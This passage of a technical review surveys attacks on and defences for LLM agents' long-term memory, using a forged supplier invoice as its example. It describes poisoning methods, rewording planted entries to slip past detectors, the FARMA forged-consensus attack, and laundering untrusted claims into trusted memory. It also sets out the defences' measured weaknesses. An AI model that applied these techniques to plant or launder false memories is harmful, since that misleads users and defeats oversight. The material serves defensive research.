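Developers who run their own model could instead look for signs of a conflict in its activations as it processes a prompt. Laraspata, Castellano and Vessio (2026) reproduced an earlier experiment of this kind in *Analyzing the Correlation Between Hallucinations and Knowledge Conflicts in Large Language Models*. The experiment used 4,746 questions, each paired with one passage that supported the expected answer and another that contradicted it. The researchers recorded LLaMA-3-8B's activations on each question with each passage, and trained a linear probe to tell which kind of passage the model had been given. At layer 13 of 32, the probe was right about 80%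 of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The probe is too inaccurate to block claims automatically. If 1% of incoming claims conflicted with the model's knowledge, and the probe correctly classified 80% of both conflicting and non-conflicting claims, only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. It might still help to choose which claims to check by other means.

Other work has found related signals. In *RevPRAG* (2024), activations differed visibly between correct and poisoned answers in two models of that period. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, predicted whether an answer was correct with about 75% accuracy from the activations at its first token. Their activation-based measure also separated correct from incorrect context better than asking the model did. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) uses a conflict probe to mark passages that contradict the model's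 knowledge so that the model gives them more weight, which is sensible when the documents are trustworthy and the model is out of date. A defender could instead use the same signal to hold those passages back.

The classifiers that Pulipaka and colleagues trained on activations did much better, scoring 0.93 to 0.99, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Their task was easier because the poisoned documents contained a request to save something, so the results give little evidence of how well the classifiers would detect plain false statements.

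Probes that judge truth directly have a further weakness. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe on Gemma 3 to separate factual from non-factual answers to yes/no questions, then measured how its verdicts changed during a conversation. For each question they subtracted the probe's score for the wrong answer from its score for the right one, and added up the differences:

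margin = Σ [*φ*(*q*, *a*⁺) − *φ*(*q*, *a*⁻)]

Here *φ* is the probe's score, *q* is a question, and *a*⁺ and *a*⁻ are its right and wrong answers. The margin started out positive. It turned negative for questions on the topic under discussion in two conversations, one where the model claimed to be conscious and another where it made claims about chakras. This means the probe rated wrong answers to those questions as more factual than right ones. The margin stayed roughly the same for general science questions. The effect was much weaker when the text was clearly a science fiction story.

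These conversations were strange, and an invoice probably has a smaller effect. But the result fits Slocum and colleagues' finding that a prompt alone could fool an ordinary truth probe. A probe applied to a claim after the model has processed the attacker's document may be measuring the document's content.

*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) argues that such signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something from training, not whether a statement is true. If so, a probe could detect a clash over the capital of France but would respond to 4417 and 9052 in much the same way. A probe also requires access to the model's activations, which a firm that rents a proprietary model over the internet doesn't normally have.

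## Can stored memories be used to check one another?

Even if the bookkeeping assistant has no trusted node for Harrow Timber's account, it may hold other memories that mention the account. If four past payments went to 4417, a new note that gives 9052 stands out. A consensus check treats an entry as suspect when it disagrees with related entries. An anomaly detector flags an entry because its text, or the way it arrived, is unusual. Neither needs an outside reference, but both rely on most of the entries they compare being sound.

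### A vote among five memories

Suppose the assistant retrieves five entries and uses the account number that most of them give.

| Entries giving 4417 | Entries giving 9052 | Entries that don't mention the account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 4417 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 4417 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 9052 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 | Tie |

Three planted entries win a vote of five whether the store holds fifty entries or ten thousand, because the assistant retrieves entries about Harrow Timber's account and the planted ones are about that account. If it instead drew five entries at random from ten thousand, the chance of drawing all three planted ones would be less than one in ten billion. The sound entries therefore need a majority among those retrieved, and they can lack one even when 99.97% of the store is genuine. Karunanidhi's experiment planted three false exchanges for each question, enough to win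 a vote of five.

The last row is probably the most common case for a fact like this. A firm may record a supplier's account only once, so a single planted entry produces a tie, and notes about deliveries or prices can't break it. Voting works better for routines because they leave more records, such as how the firm handled each invoice.

### How A-MemGuard compares memories

The consensus check in *A-MemGuard* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) is designed to run each time an agent retrieves memories. Several later studies use this same check as their point of comparison.

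1. The agent retrieves the memories most relevant to the request, four in the main tests.
2. A language model takes each memory separately and works out what response it would lead to. It condenses this reasoning into a chain of entities and relations, such as Harrow Timber → is paid through → account ending 4417.
3. A language model reads all the chains and writes a consensus plan, based on the most frequent or most coherent line of reasoning.
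4. It compares each chain with that plan, and the agent discards the memories whose chains don't fit.
5. The rejected chains go into a second store, called the lesson memory.
6. The agent drafts a plan from the remaining memories. If the plan resembles a stored lesson, the agent has to reconsider it before acting.

The comparison covers the reasoning as well as the text because some memories do harm only in a particular situation. A rule to prioritize urgent-looking emails, for example, seems sensible but does harm when the email is a phishing attempt. The lessons are meant to stop an agent from repeating an error it has already saved as a precedent, but they could also preserve a false alarm. If Harrow Timber really changed banks, older memories would outnumber the first note about the change, and the agent could record the correct new account in its lesson memory as a mistake.

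Wei and colleagues tested the method with GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B, each with two retrieval systems. The table gives success rates, in percent, for AgentPoison, an attack that places records in memory and uses a trigger phrase to retrieve them. Each range covers the four combinations of model and retrieval system.

| Agent | At retrieval, no defence | At retrieval, A-MemGuard | Final result, no defence | Final result, A-MemGuard |
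|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 100 | 0–2.13 | 100 | 6.38–36.17 |
| Question answering | 20–37.5 | 0–17.85 | 28.18–53.84 | 17.99–42.85 |

The ICML 2026 abstract of *A-MemGuard* reports that the method cuts attack success by over 95%. That figure applies to the retrieval stage for health records; in the final results, the reduction ranged from 11% to 94%. Against a MINJA-style attack, success fell from about 67% to 26% on GPT-4o-mini and from 66% to 23% on Llama.

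Retrieving eight memories instead of two cut the attack's final success rate on health records from 42.13% to 4.25%. The extra genuine entries can outweigh the planted one, provided the attacker hasn't planted more as well.

The consensus check seems to provide most of the protection. Removing the lesson memory raised final attack success only from 36.17% to 40.63%, though it also sharply reduced accuracy on ordinary tasks. Removing the check as well raised attack success to 71.27%. The defence more than doubled token use on the health-record benchmark, from about 3,600 to 7,800, because the model has to reason about each memory separately.

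Wei and colleagues argue that consensus works because harmful memories lead to recognisably different reasoning. They turned harmless and malicious interactions into graphs and found that the two kinds of graph shared less than 1% of their links on average. But two batches of unrelated harmless interactions might also share very few exact links, so this finding is weaker support than it looks.

### Results from other researchers

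A-MemGuard has done much worse in other researchers' tests. Pan and colleagues adapted it to their benchmark and ran it on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, where it lowered average attack success only from 58.8% to 50.6%. Nearly all of the improvement came from attacks that changed the order in which the agent learned from genuine experiences, where success fell from 56.8% to 21.4%. Success stayed at 31.7% for content written directly into memory. It rose slightly, from 68.9% to 69.9%, when the attack controlled which genuine experiences the agent kept. This makes sense because an attacker who removes conflicting experiences leaves a set that is misleading but consistent.

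False alarms are another problem. In *MAFIA*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026) ran A-MemGuard's official code with GPT-5.4-mini. Among the retrieved records, it flagged about 76% of planted ones but also about 45% of genuine ones. *The Misattribution Gap* (2026) reports that in a very small test, A-MemGuard caught 7 of 14 planted entries and blocked 8 of 10 harmless ones. The attacks and models differed from those in the original paper, so these results don't refute it, but they suggest that A-MemGuard's success depends heavily on the setting.

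### Voting over random samples

Sharma (2026), in *SMSR*, proves a guarantee about how many planted entries a different kind of vote can withstand, which Wei and colleagues do not offer for their method. The system retrieves *m* candidate memories, draws a random sample of *k* from them, and has a language model answer from that sample alone. It repeats this *n* times. A judge labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the most common label determines which answer the user receives.

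If *t* of the candidates are planted, the chance that a sample contains none of them is

*p* = C(*m* − *t*, *k*) ÷ C(*m*, *k*)

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. For an odd number of runs, the chance that a malicious answer wins a majority is then at most

δ = Σ C(*n*, *i*)(1 − *p*)^*i* *p*^(*n* − *i*), summed from *i* = (*n* + 1)/2 to *n*.

This is the probability that more than half of the samples contain a planted entry. For 20 candidates and five runs with samples of five, the formula gives these figures.

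| Planted entries among the 20 | Chance that one sample is clean | Upper bound on a malicious majority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 10.4% |
| 2 | 55% | 40.2% |
| 3 | 40% | 68.4% |

In 450 trials with one planted entry among about 20 candidates, Sharma measured an attack success rate of 8.0%, compared with 93–100% without the defence. A check modelled on A-MemGuard did about as well against a single planted entry, but it has no proven bound.

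The proof requires a known limit on the number of planted candidates. It also assumes that a clean sample never leads to a malicious answer, that the runs are independent and that the judge labels answers correctly. A judge could label 4417 correct and 9052 malicious only if it already had the account number. The guarantee covers only false answers, so the assistant may still fail to give the true one. If only one of the 20 candidates gives 4417, three quarters of the samples will leave it out, and the assistant will usually have no basis for an answer.

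The vote also has to compare meanings. Suppose two runs give the same false answer word for word, while three give the true answer, each in different words. A program that counts identical texts will pick the false answer, because it gets two votes and each version of the true answer gets only one. Sharma calls this the consistent minority effect and uses the judge's labels to avoid it.

### Scoring new entries

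Anomaly scoring can examine an entry before the system stores it. The detector that Gowda (2026), in *MEMSAD*, proposes looks for entries that resemble users' questions too closely, on the reasoning that an attacker has to make a planted entry similar to a question to get it retrieved. In its basic form, the score of a candidate *c* is its highest similarity to any question *q* in a record *H* of recent ones:

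*s*(*c*) = max cos(*E*(*c*), *E*(*q*)), for *q* in *H*

Here *E*(*c*) is the embedding of *c*, and the cosine measures how similar two embeddings are. The system scores a set of genuine entries, calculates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those scores, and rejects a candidate if *s*(*c*) > μ + κσ. Gowda sets κ to 2.

Under the paper's first theorem, any small, continuous change to an entry's embedding that lowers this score also makes the entry less similar to the question it most resembles. An attacker therefore has to accept a lower retrieval rank to avoid detection. Gowda's actual score averages the highest similarity with the mean similarity to all recent questions, so the link between the score and retrieval rank is weaker and requires an additional assumption.

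A second result guarantees detection when

*s*(planted) − *s*(closest genuine entry) > κσ + η

Both similarities are to the question under attack, and η allows for error in estimating the threshold. The guarantee assumes that this question is already in the record and is fairly typical, and that the genuine entries used for calibration are representative. It also requires the planted entry to match the question much better than any genuine one does. The false note about Harrow Timber might not meet this requirement, because it could be identical to the true note except for four digits. The difference in similarity would then be close to zero, and the guarantee would not apply. The two notes would also get nearly the same score, so the detector would probably accept both or reject both.

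Real text doesn't change continuously either, because an attacker replaces whole words. Gowda shows that replacing four or five words per entry with synonyms got 80–100% of planted entries past the detector with no measured loss of retrieval. Even without the synonyms, the detector caught only 40% of MINJA's entries and 20% of those from an attack that needs only one interaction. It caught none of AgentPoison's entries until Gowda calibrated it on questions containing the trigger, and then it caught them all. It raised no false alarms in this comparison.

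The abstract also reports that a combination of defences caught every attack with no false alarms. Gowda defines this combination as a hidden mark on legitimate entries, pattern rules and a topic check, without the anomaly score. In the simulation, the mark alone caught every attack, and it identifies who wrote an entry rather than detecting anomalies.

A more familiar kind of detector flags entries that look unlike the agent's past notes. *Proof-of-Execution Memory* tests one against forged notes claiming that an agent has already done a safety check. With the threshold set to keep genuine notes, attacks on two GPT models still succeeded 78% of the time with openly worded forgeries and 85% with subtler ones. The subtle forgeries were hard to detect because their familiarity scores, which ranged from 0.100 to 0.294, overlapped with those of genuine notes, which ranged from 0.111 to 0.286.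 This detector counted shared words, so one based on embeddings might separate them better.

### Who wrote the entries, and when

Planted entries can also stand out because they are saved at about the same time. *MemShield* (Deshmukh, Das and Kiran, 2026) examines the writer, time and context tag of each retrieved entry. A tag might identify the session in which the agent saved the entry. The method calculates the share of pairs written close together, how often the same writer recurs, and the largest share of entries with the same tag. A small statistical model combines these measures into a score without using the entries' text.

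In one example, three of four retrieved entries came from the same writer within four seconds and in the same session. Three of the six possible pairs were therefore close in time, giving 0.50. The four entries had two different writers, also giving 0.50, and three of the four shared a tag, giving 0.75. The combined score was 0.91, above the threshold of 0.78, so the system flagged the whole group, even though the false entries outnumbered the true one three to one. When the metadata isn't suspicious enough, a language model judges each entry separately.

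Across 48 combinations of models, retrievers and datasets, MemShield caught 99% of poisoned groups, while the language-model judge alone caught 38%. The metadata score caught 99% by itself, so the judge added almost nothing to detection. MemShield used about two thirds fewer model calls than judging every entry.

MemShield's guarantee concerns false alarms and says nothing about catching attacks. The judge's threshold comes from *N* clean groups, and the chance that it flags a new clean group is at most

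α + 1/(*N* + 1) = 0.05 + 1/31 ≈ 8.2%

with α = 0.05 and *N* = 30. This assumes that the new group resembles the calibration groups statistically, which might stop being true if the firm began to use the assistant differently. The bound is an average over settings and covers only the judge. The metadata score adds false alarms of its own, since its threshold is set so that about 5% of clean groups exceed it. Deshmukh and Das describe the combined system in their abstract as within the 8.2% bound, but the conference slides give a mean false positive rate of 9.6%, with 23 of the 48 combinations above 10%.

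MemShield covers only attacks in which at least two of the retrieved entries are planted, so a single forged Harrow Timber invoice is outside its scope. Detection was 73% with two planted entries and 93% with three. It also fell to 73% when the attacker varied the writers, and to 47% when the attacker disguised all three kinds of clue. Honest entries can share these clues, for instance if the bookkeeper loads a month of invoices in one session.

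A-MemGuard can outvote one planted entry when several genuine entries address the same point, while MemShield needs several planted entries to compare. An attacker could defeat both by planting a few entries through different accounts over several weeks.

### Forged entries that become the consensus

In July 2026, *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* introduced FARMA, an attack that builds a false majority among an agent's notes about its own earlier reasoning. The attacker plants three notes suggesting that a required check has already been done, then adds ten more that cite the first three as precedent. In the bookkeeping example, the notes might suggest that someone had already confirmed Harrow Timber's new account. Using false corroboration to gain authority also matters when a system judges sources.

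FARMA assumes that the attacker can write to memory and label the notes as the agent's own, which the author of an invoice normally can't do. The paper reports 50 trials for each result. The table shows attack success in percent. The health-record figures were the same for GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, and the other two agents used GPT-4o-mini.

| Agent | No defence | A-MemGuard, simple rules | A-MemGuard, model as judge | SENTINEL |
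|---|---|---|---|---|
| Health records | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Question answering | 52 | 46 | not tested | 6 |
| Shopping | 48 | 38 | not tested | 0 |

A-MemGuard made no difference on health records because the forged notes agreed with one another and had become the norm. The other two agents had search results or product listings as well as their memories, and this competing evidence may explain why the attack worked less often on them.

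SENTINEL, the paper's own defence, has five layers, but only the last one mattered here. Removing it raised attack success on health records from 0 to 100%, while removing any other layer changed nothing. This layer, called the Reasoning Guard, looks for five signs of forgery:

- an outside source presenting its content as the agent's own reasoning
- a claim to follow more earlier runs than the store contains
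- many phrases typical of forged decision logs
- a claim of a perfect record over a large number of runs
- a stock opening or format.

Each sign contributes up to 0.2 to a note's score, and the guard rejects notes that score above 0.5, so a rejected note must show at least three signs. The second sign compares the note with the store. For example, a note that cites 15 earlier runs is suspicious if the store holds only four. The other signs depend mainly on the note's wording or declared source, and the researchers compiled the list of phrases by studying FARMA's own templates.

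That makes the near-zero success rates less impressive than they look. Zero successes in 50 trials is also compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. SENTINEL rejected none of 326 harmless notes (300 from agents with clean memories and 26 written by hand), so its false positive rate on similar notes is probably below about 1%. But the guard gave no significant protection against reworded forgeries in a preliminary test.

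*Proof-of-Execution Memory*, published the following month, confirms this with a reproduction of SENTINEL. The defence stopped every openly worded forgery, but reworded ones succeeded about as often as with no defence. They succeeded in 99–100% of trials on the two GPT models and 44% on Llama 3.1 8B. The reproduction also rejected genuine notes written in the style of an audit log, because genuine and forged logs can contain the same words.

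## Does it help to judge the source instead of the statement?

An attacker who forges an invoice chooses its wording, so a check on that wording relies on material the attacker supplied. The attacker has much less control over how the text reaches the assistant. The number 9052 came from an email attachment, while 4417 came from the accounting system, which outsiders can't write to. A memory system can record the source of each number when storing it, without knowing which number is right. Singh's cap on the trust given to each channel is one way to use this information.

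### What a provenance label records

Aegis, the memory system that Karunanidhi tested, gives every memory a trust level based on the channel it arrived through. Text from the user and the system's own configuration gets a high level. Tool output, web pages and notes from other agents count as untrusted. A program that writes to the memory can choose a level below its own but not above it.

Software can assign such a label without any knowledge of the subject, because the label depends only on where the text came from, such as an email attachment. The label therefore can't show whether the text is true. An honest notice of new bank details and the thief's invoice both arrive by email, so they get the same label. If the bookkeeper mistypes a digit, the software labels the wrong number as trusted.

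A single trust level records little about a memory. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, recommends also recording when each memory was written, how it has been updated, where it was later used, and any conflicts or withdrawals. Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) add in *When Memory Becomes Authority* that what a source can establish depends on how the memory will be used. A calendar can establish that an hour is free, but not that the user wants a meeting then. Similarly, an email from Harrow Timber may be good enough evidence that a delivery will be late, but not good enough to justify sending money somewhere new.

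Dash and colleagues recommend recording each entry's source when it is stored, so that the system can later demote or quarantine untrusted entries. Demotion seems gentler because it removes nothing from the memory.

### Ranking by trust

Aegis demotes untrusted memories through the score that decides which ones the model gets to read. Two terms of the score matter here:

score = *w*ₛ × similarity + *w*ₜ × trust

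Similarity measures how closely a memory matches the question. Trust is 0 for untrusted memories, 0.7 for ordinary conversation with the user (the "internal" level) and 1 for the system itself. The weights *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ set how much each term counts. The full score has three more terms, which cancel out when two memories have the same values for them.

Suppose a genuine internal memory has similarity *g* to the question and a planted untrusted one has similarity *p*. The genuine memory ranks higher when

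*w*ₛ*g* + 0.7*w*ₜ > *w*ₛ*p*

Moving the similarities to one side and dividing by *w*ₛ gives

*p* − *g* < 0.7*w*ₜ ÷ *w*ₛ

The right-hand side is the margin, the similarity advantage at which a planted memory draws level. (Karunanidhi's sentence introducing this inequality has the direction reversed, but a figure caption in the paper gives it correctly.)

Aegis shipped with *w*ₛ = 0.60 and *w*ₜ = 0.15, for a margin of 0.175. The planted exchanges reused the wording of the questions, which gave them an advantage of 0.32 over the genuine evidence. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to 0.45 and 0.35, which raised the margin to 0.544. The table shows the results on the 120 questions from the original poisoning experiment.

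| Set-up | Margin | Accuracy | Planted share of retrieved context | Questions with a planted memory ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing planted | – | 0.850 | 0% | 0% |
| Planted, no trust term | 0 | 0.300 | 20.0% | 100% |
| Planted, shipped weights | 0.175 | 0.317 | 20.0% | 87% |
| Planted, corrected weights | 0.544 | 0.475 | 8.8% | 2% |

The shipped weights made no statistically detectable difference (*p* = 0.80). Karunanidhi, who helps build Aegis, admits that they were set by intuition and that a three-line calculation would have revealed the problem. The corrected weights recovered just under a third of the lost accuracy.

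### When the honest evidence is untrusted

Every untrusted memory in that experiment was false, so a ranking could do well simply by hiding everything untrusted. Karunanidhi built two more test sets to find out whether that was happening.

One set kept the planted exchanges and also applied the untrusted label to a random fifth of the genuine exchanges that contained no evidence for the answer. About 94% of the untrusted material was now honest, so the label did not reliably indicate falsehood. The corrected weights still raised accuracy from 0.317 to 0.700, but they also removed all the honest untrusted exchanges from the retrieved context. This did no harm because none of those exchanges held an answer, and it may have helped by removing distractions. Karunanidhi therefore treats 0.700 as an upper limit on the benefit.

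The other set contained no planted exchanges, and the exchanges that held the answers were labeled untrusted. With the corrected weights, none of those exchanges reached the model, and accuracy was 0.0417 (5 of 120 questions), compared with 0.858 without the trust term. The model said it didn't know in 96.2% of its answers.

The collapse happens because, at the corrected weights, an untrusted memory ranks below any internal memory whose similarity is within 0.544 of its own. A long chat history easily contains 15 internal memories with a similarity above about 0.46. These take all 15 places, so even an untrusted memory that matches the question perfectly is left out.

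The planted exchanges in the first experiment still filled 8.8% of the context, more than this genuine evidence did, because they copied the wording of the questions. Genuine evidence would not normally do that. These weights therefore suppressed genuine information from an untrusted channel more than false facts planted by an attacker who could guess the question.

Karunanidhi concludes that no trust weight works in a score of this form, because any weight that holds back such an attacker also excludes honest untrusted content. This is probably right, but the paper tested only two weights above zero, with one embedding model. Weights of 0.50 and 0.25, for instance, would give a margin of 0.35, just above the attacker's 0.32. They would probably still exclude most of the honest evidence, but nobody has measured this.

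Few systems would receive all their evidence through untrusted channels. Karunanidhi expects the loss to be proportional to the untrusted share, so a system with 10% of its evidence untrusted would fail to answer about 10% of the questions it could otherwise answer. That share could be high for the bookkeeping assistant, because much of what a firm knows about its suppliers comes from their emails.

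As an alternative, Karunanidhi proposes a quota, which would cap the share of the retrieved context that untrusted memories can occupy and guarantee them some room below the cap. The paper neither builds nor tests one. A quota might not work well against this attack. Each question had only three planted exchanges, so a cap of three places out of 15 would have changed nothing. Under a tighter cap, the planted exchanges would still take the remaining places ahead of honest untrusted ones because they match the question better, and one false account number in the context may be enough to misdirect a payment.

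### Telling the model where a claim came from

A system could instead leave the ranking unchanged and tell the model the source of each memory. Kwon tested this with an agent that grants or denies requests for access. The agent's memory included a false entry that a user called Alice had an administrator's clearance, and Kwon varied the wording of that entry. The table shows the percentage of requests that the agent wrongly granted with each of five models.

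| Wording of the false memory | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | GPT-4o mini | Qwen 2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat statement | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, attributed to a user | 81 | 47 | 79 | 81 | 81 |
| The same, attributed to an official system | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 | 81 |
| Alice is "probably" an administrator | 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 | 24 |

Except in one case with Haiku, the models' decisions depended on how confidently a statement was worded and hardly at all on its source. Some hedges also had no effect. Four of the five models granted as many requests when Alice was "reportedly" an administrator in the memory as when the hedge was left out. In a related test, an "unverified" tag next to a confident statement lowered wrong grants only from 72% to between 28% and 52%. A firm instruction to distrust the memory eliminated wrong grants, but the agents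 then referred every request to a person, even when the memory was correct.

*Whose Facts Win?* (2026) seems to contradict this. When two attributed claims conflicted, 11 of 13 models ranked institutional sources above individuals. The results may differ because the false memory was the only claim Kwon's agent had. When Kwon added an authoritative directory that gave Alice's true clearance, the three models tested made no wrong grants. This is a reason to show the assistant the 4417 entry whenever it retrieves 9052. Showing both entries doesn't make attributions in the text any safer, because a forger can write "confirmed by the bank" on an invoice as easily as a number.

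A label works much better when the system keeps it separate from the text of the memory. Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs of conversations, each containing the same claim and followed by the same task. In one version, the user stated the claim, which authorised the agent to act on it. In the other, the claim came from a tool, a third party or the assistant, and the user never adopted it. When the memory contained only the claim, seven models took the forbidden action in 50.3% of the unauthorised cases. Naming the source in the text of the memory lowered this to 40.5%, while a separate label stating what the memory could authorise lowered it to 5.8%. The models carried out authorised tasks slightly more often with the separate label than without it (53.9% against 49.4%).

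GPT-5.4 mini was a large exception to the average, and still took the forbidden action in 33.1% of cases when given the label. A separate program that reads the label and blocks the action wouldn't depend on the model to heed the label.

Zhan and colleagues also tested labels that a system assigns automatically. A language model picked the message that best supported each memory, and a fixed rule turned the role of that message into a label. In a full run from conversation to action, forbidden actions fell from 16.9% to none in 350 cases, and the success rate on authorised tasks stayed at about 40%. The rule was crude because it gave everything from a tool the lowest label. It would treat the bookkeeping assistant's accounting system like any web page unless the firm listed that system as an authoritative tool.

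### How the source gets lost

A label is useful only if it is still there when the assistant acts. It often disappears during consolidation, when a language model condenses conversations into short memories. Zhan and colleagues combined seven ways of writing memories with seven models and found this problem in 48 of the 49 combinations; the other stored none of the unauthorised claims. On average, the systems left out 74.0% of these claims, stored 8.2% with the limits of their source intact, and stored 17.8% as if they had more authority than they did. About two thirds of the stored claims had therefore lost the limits on their use.

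Kwon's tests show the same loss in commercial products. Mem0 and LangMem turned every tentative remark into a plain fact. The cause isn't one particular model, because four different models in Mem0's extraction step each did this to at least four of five tentative remarks. Zep, a hosted graph memory, did a little better. In tests with 12 invented people, it never turned "probably" into a fact, but it dropped the attribution for all 12 and turned rumour into fact for 11.

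This can happen without an attacker. In another of Kwon's tests, Alice really had been an administrator, but she lost that clearance in a session that never reached the memory. Both products still stored her old clearance as a definite fact, and the agent wrongly granted 69% of requests with Mem0 and 75% with LangMem.

In one test, telling the extraction model to preserve the speaker's degree of certainty lowered wrong grants from 45% to 10%, but the agent still acted on statements that had been confident from the start. Kwon calls this hygiene rather than a defence, because an attacker can write confidently in the first place, and invoices are always worded that way.

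The type of source text may affect whether a memory keeps the signs of how well founded a claim was. *Explicit, Not Longer* (2026) cites earlier work in which 55% of memories drawn from conversational hearsay lost these signs, compared with 7% of those drawn from business email. *FACTWASH* (2026) describes seven checks that compare a memory with its source text to find such losses, such as a missing attribution or "if". The checks need a copy of the original and don't test whether the claim is true.

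Ordinary programming mistakes can erase provenance too. *How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (2026) reports that its system's consolidation step rebuilt the details of each merged entry from a fixed list of fields and silently dropped everything else, including the count of how many observations supported the entry. An automatic test now checks for this. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that inspecting a memory's wording at retrieval cannot recover provenance that an earlier step discarded.

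Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, avoid this by keeping the labels in fields that the language model can't edit. Their rule for summaries is that a claim has no more authority than the least trusted source supporting it:

authority(claim) ≤ min authority(source), over all sources that support the claim

If the assistant combines the accounting record and the forged invoice into one note, the account number in that note has only the authority of the invoice it came from. Before a payment, a program finds the memories that supplied the account number and requires a recorded confirmation from the user. A confirmed memory about Harrow Timber's delivery days doesn't meet this requirement, because it didn't supply the number.

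When one model wrote the memories and there was no defence, 93.3% of attacks in the synthetic tests succeeded. With the rule in place, no unauthorised high-risk action got through in any test. Xu and colleagues say this result holds only if the labels are correct. A platform that mislabels an email as the user's own words would lose the protection.

### Laundering and Louck's theorem

An attacker can exploit these same losses. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) identifies three ways to launder an untrusted claim.

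- **The agent's own summary.** The assistant reads the forged invoice and notes that Harrow Timber's account ends 9052. The note later looks like the assistant's own knowledge.
- **An echo from a trusted tool.** The assistant searches the firm's document archive, which returns the forged invoice. The system labels the result as coming from the archive.
- **Manufactured corroboration.** The thief sends an invoice, a reminder and a notice of changed details, and the system counts three sources in agreement.

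Louck calls a defence malleable if an attacker can use some sequence of these laundering steps to raise a memory's authority without the consent of a trusted source or the user. A defence *D* gives each memory *x* an authority level, with untrusted < agent < trusted, and it is malleable if *D*(*τ*(*x*)) > *D*(*x*) for some *x* and some sequence of steps *τ*.

The theorem's three parts all concern a small formal model with three memory slots, at most two sessions and a requirement that two independent trusted sources approve a value.

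1. **Content and derivation links aren't enough.** If the decision depends on a memory's content, or on a link to its source that rewriting can break, an attacker can cause a forbidden action. The shortest route is to get an untrusted claim stored, have the agent paraphrase it and wait for the agent to act.
2. **The system must fix the origin when it writes the memory.** Without this, the model can again reach a forbidden action.
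3. **Authority tied to origin is enough.** The condition is that authority rises only when two independent trusted sources approve the value or the user authorises that exact action.

A model checker, a program that explores every state a formal model can reach, confirmed each part. For the third part, it covered all 3,270 reachable states. Louck extends that part to any number of memories and sessions, using a property that every step preserves. The checker verified this property for the small model, but no program has checked the written argument for the extension.

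The theorem assumes that the system always records the true origin, that it authenticates each channel and that the attacker doesn't control how the user gives approval. Under these assumptions, the third part is close to a restatement of the rule, since the model's condition for acting is also its definition of security. A designer learns more from the first two parts, because they rule out defences that look reasonable. They also bear on the ranking experiment, because Karunanidhi assumed that the attacker couldn't raise the trust level of a planted memory, and cites Louck as a reason to doubt that assumption.

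### A payment under origin-bound authority

Louck's design would handle the invoice as follows.

1. A monitoring program labels the invoice as untrusted when it arrives, because it came by email. The assistant can store what it says, but the stored entry can't authorise an action.
2. Everything derived from the invoice inherits the label, including the assistant's notes. The output of a trusted tool also becomes untrusted if any of its inputs were.
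3. When the assistant tries to pay 9052, the program checks whether that number came from an untrusted memory. If it didn't, the payment goes ahead.
4. If it did, the program looks for two independent trusted sources that give the same number, such as the firm's supplier register and a confirmation service run by the bank. Three emails from the thief count for nothing here.
5. If it doesn't find them, it asks the bookkeeper to approve this payment. The approval works once, for one account and one amount, and changing either cancels it.

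This gives Harrow Timber a way to change banks, which a low rank in a search does not. The weak point is the last step, because the bookkeeper might approve the payment without phoning the supplier.

Louck compared the design with examples of other defences on eight models. The table shows the percentage of attacks that led the model to take the action the attacker wanted. The laundering column averages the three methods.

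| Defence | Direct attack | Laundered attack |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 68 |
| Trust score based on content | 0 | 68 |
| Links from each memory to its source | 0 | 47 |
| Controls that cover a single session | 84 | 68 |
| Authority bound to origin | 0 | 0 |

All five allowed every legitimate action that trusted sources had backed. The design also stopped all 1,152 attempts that used four published attacks, which succeeded 38.2% of the time without a defence. With Mem0 as the memory, the attack success rate fell from 50% to zero in 96 trials. Mem0 rewrote the content as usual, but the labels survived because the monitoring program kept its own record of them.

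These zeros mostly follow from the rule, because the monitor in the tests assigned the correct labels and the rule bars the agent from acting on untrusted values. The results show that the program implements the rule and that the rule leaves room for legitimate work. They don't show how often a real firm's software would assign the right label. Louck also wrote the tested versions of the competing defences. The one based on links, for example, treats any memory whose link is missing as trusted. A stricter version that treated such memories as untrusted stopped every attack through summaries, but let through 74% of echoes from trusted tools and blocked all the legitimate actions whose origin was unclear.

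Requiring two sources limits the damage when one of them is compromised. In tests with three models, attacks never succeeded with one compromised source, but succeeded 67% of the time with two independent ones. Attacks using two compromised sources that shared an upstream provider also succeeded 67% of the time if the program counted the sources separately, and never if it detected the connection. A supplier register and a payment system that copy from the same spreadsheet should therefore count as one source.

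The program must also work out which memory supplied the account number. It can read the number from the payment request, but some of the tests traced it back to a memory by matching text, which an attacker could evade. A model might also assemble the number from fragments in several documents.

The design controls the assistant's actions but not its answers. If the bookkeeper asks for Harrow Timber's account number and types the reply into the bank's website, the check never runs because the assistant makes no payment. *Ground Truth First* (2026) tested a memory that might help here because it stores third parties' statements as claims. Its entry would record that an invoice gives the account as ending 9052. The assistant asserted none of the planted falsehoods in 42 trials, but these covered only 14 different falsehoods, and nobody adapted them to defeat the system. The study also found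 a leak in its own system through one of the laundering routes that Louck describes.

Correctly identifying the source of each message can still mislead if some of the user's messages are missing. The bookkeeper might write "pay Harrow Timber's invoice" and then "wait until I've phoned them". If compaction drops the second message, the instruction to pay still comes from the user. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) addresses this by requiring the program that authorises an action to work from all the user's messages in the session, in their original order.

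### What a signature proves

A system can protect its labels and entries with cryptographic signatures. In Sharma's system, the server combines each entry's text, session and time with a secret key to produce a short code. Nobody without the key can produce a valid code, and any change to the entry makes its code invalid. When the assistant retrieves memories, the server discards any without a valid code.

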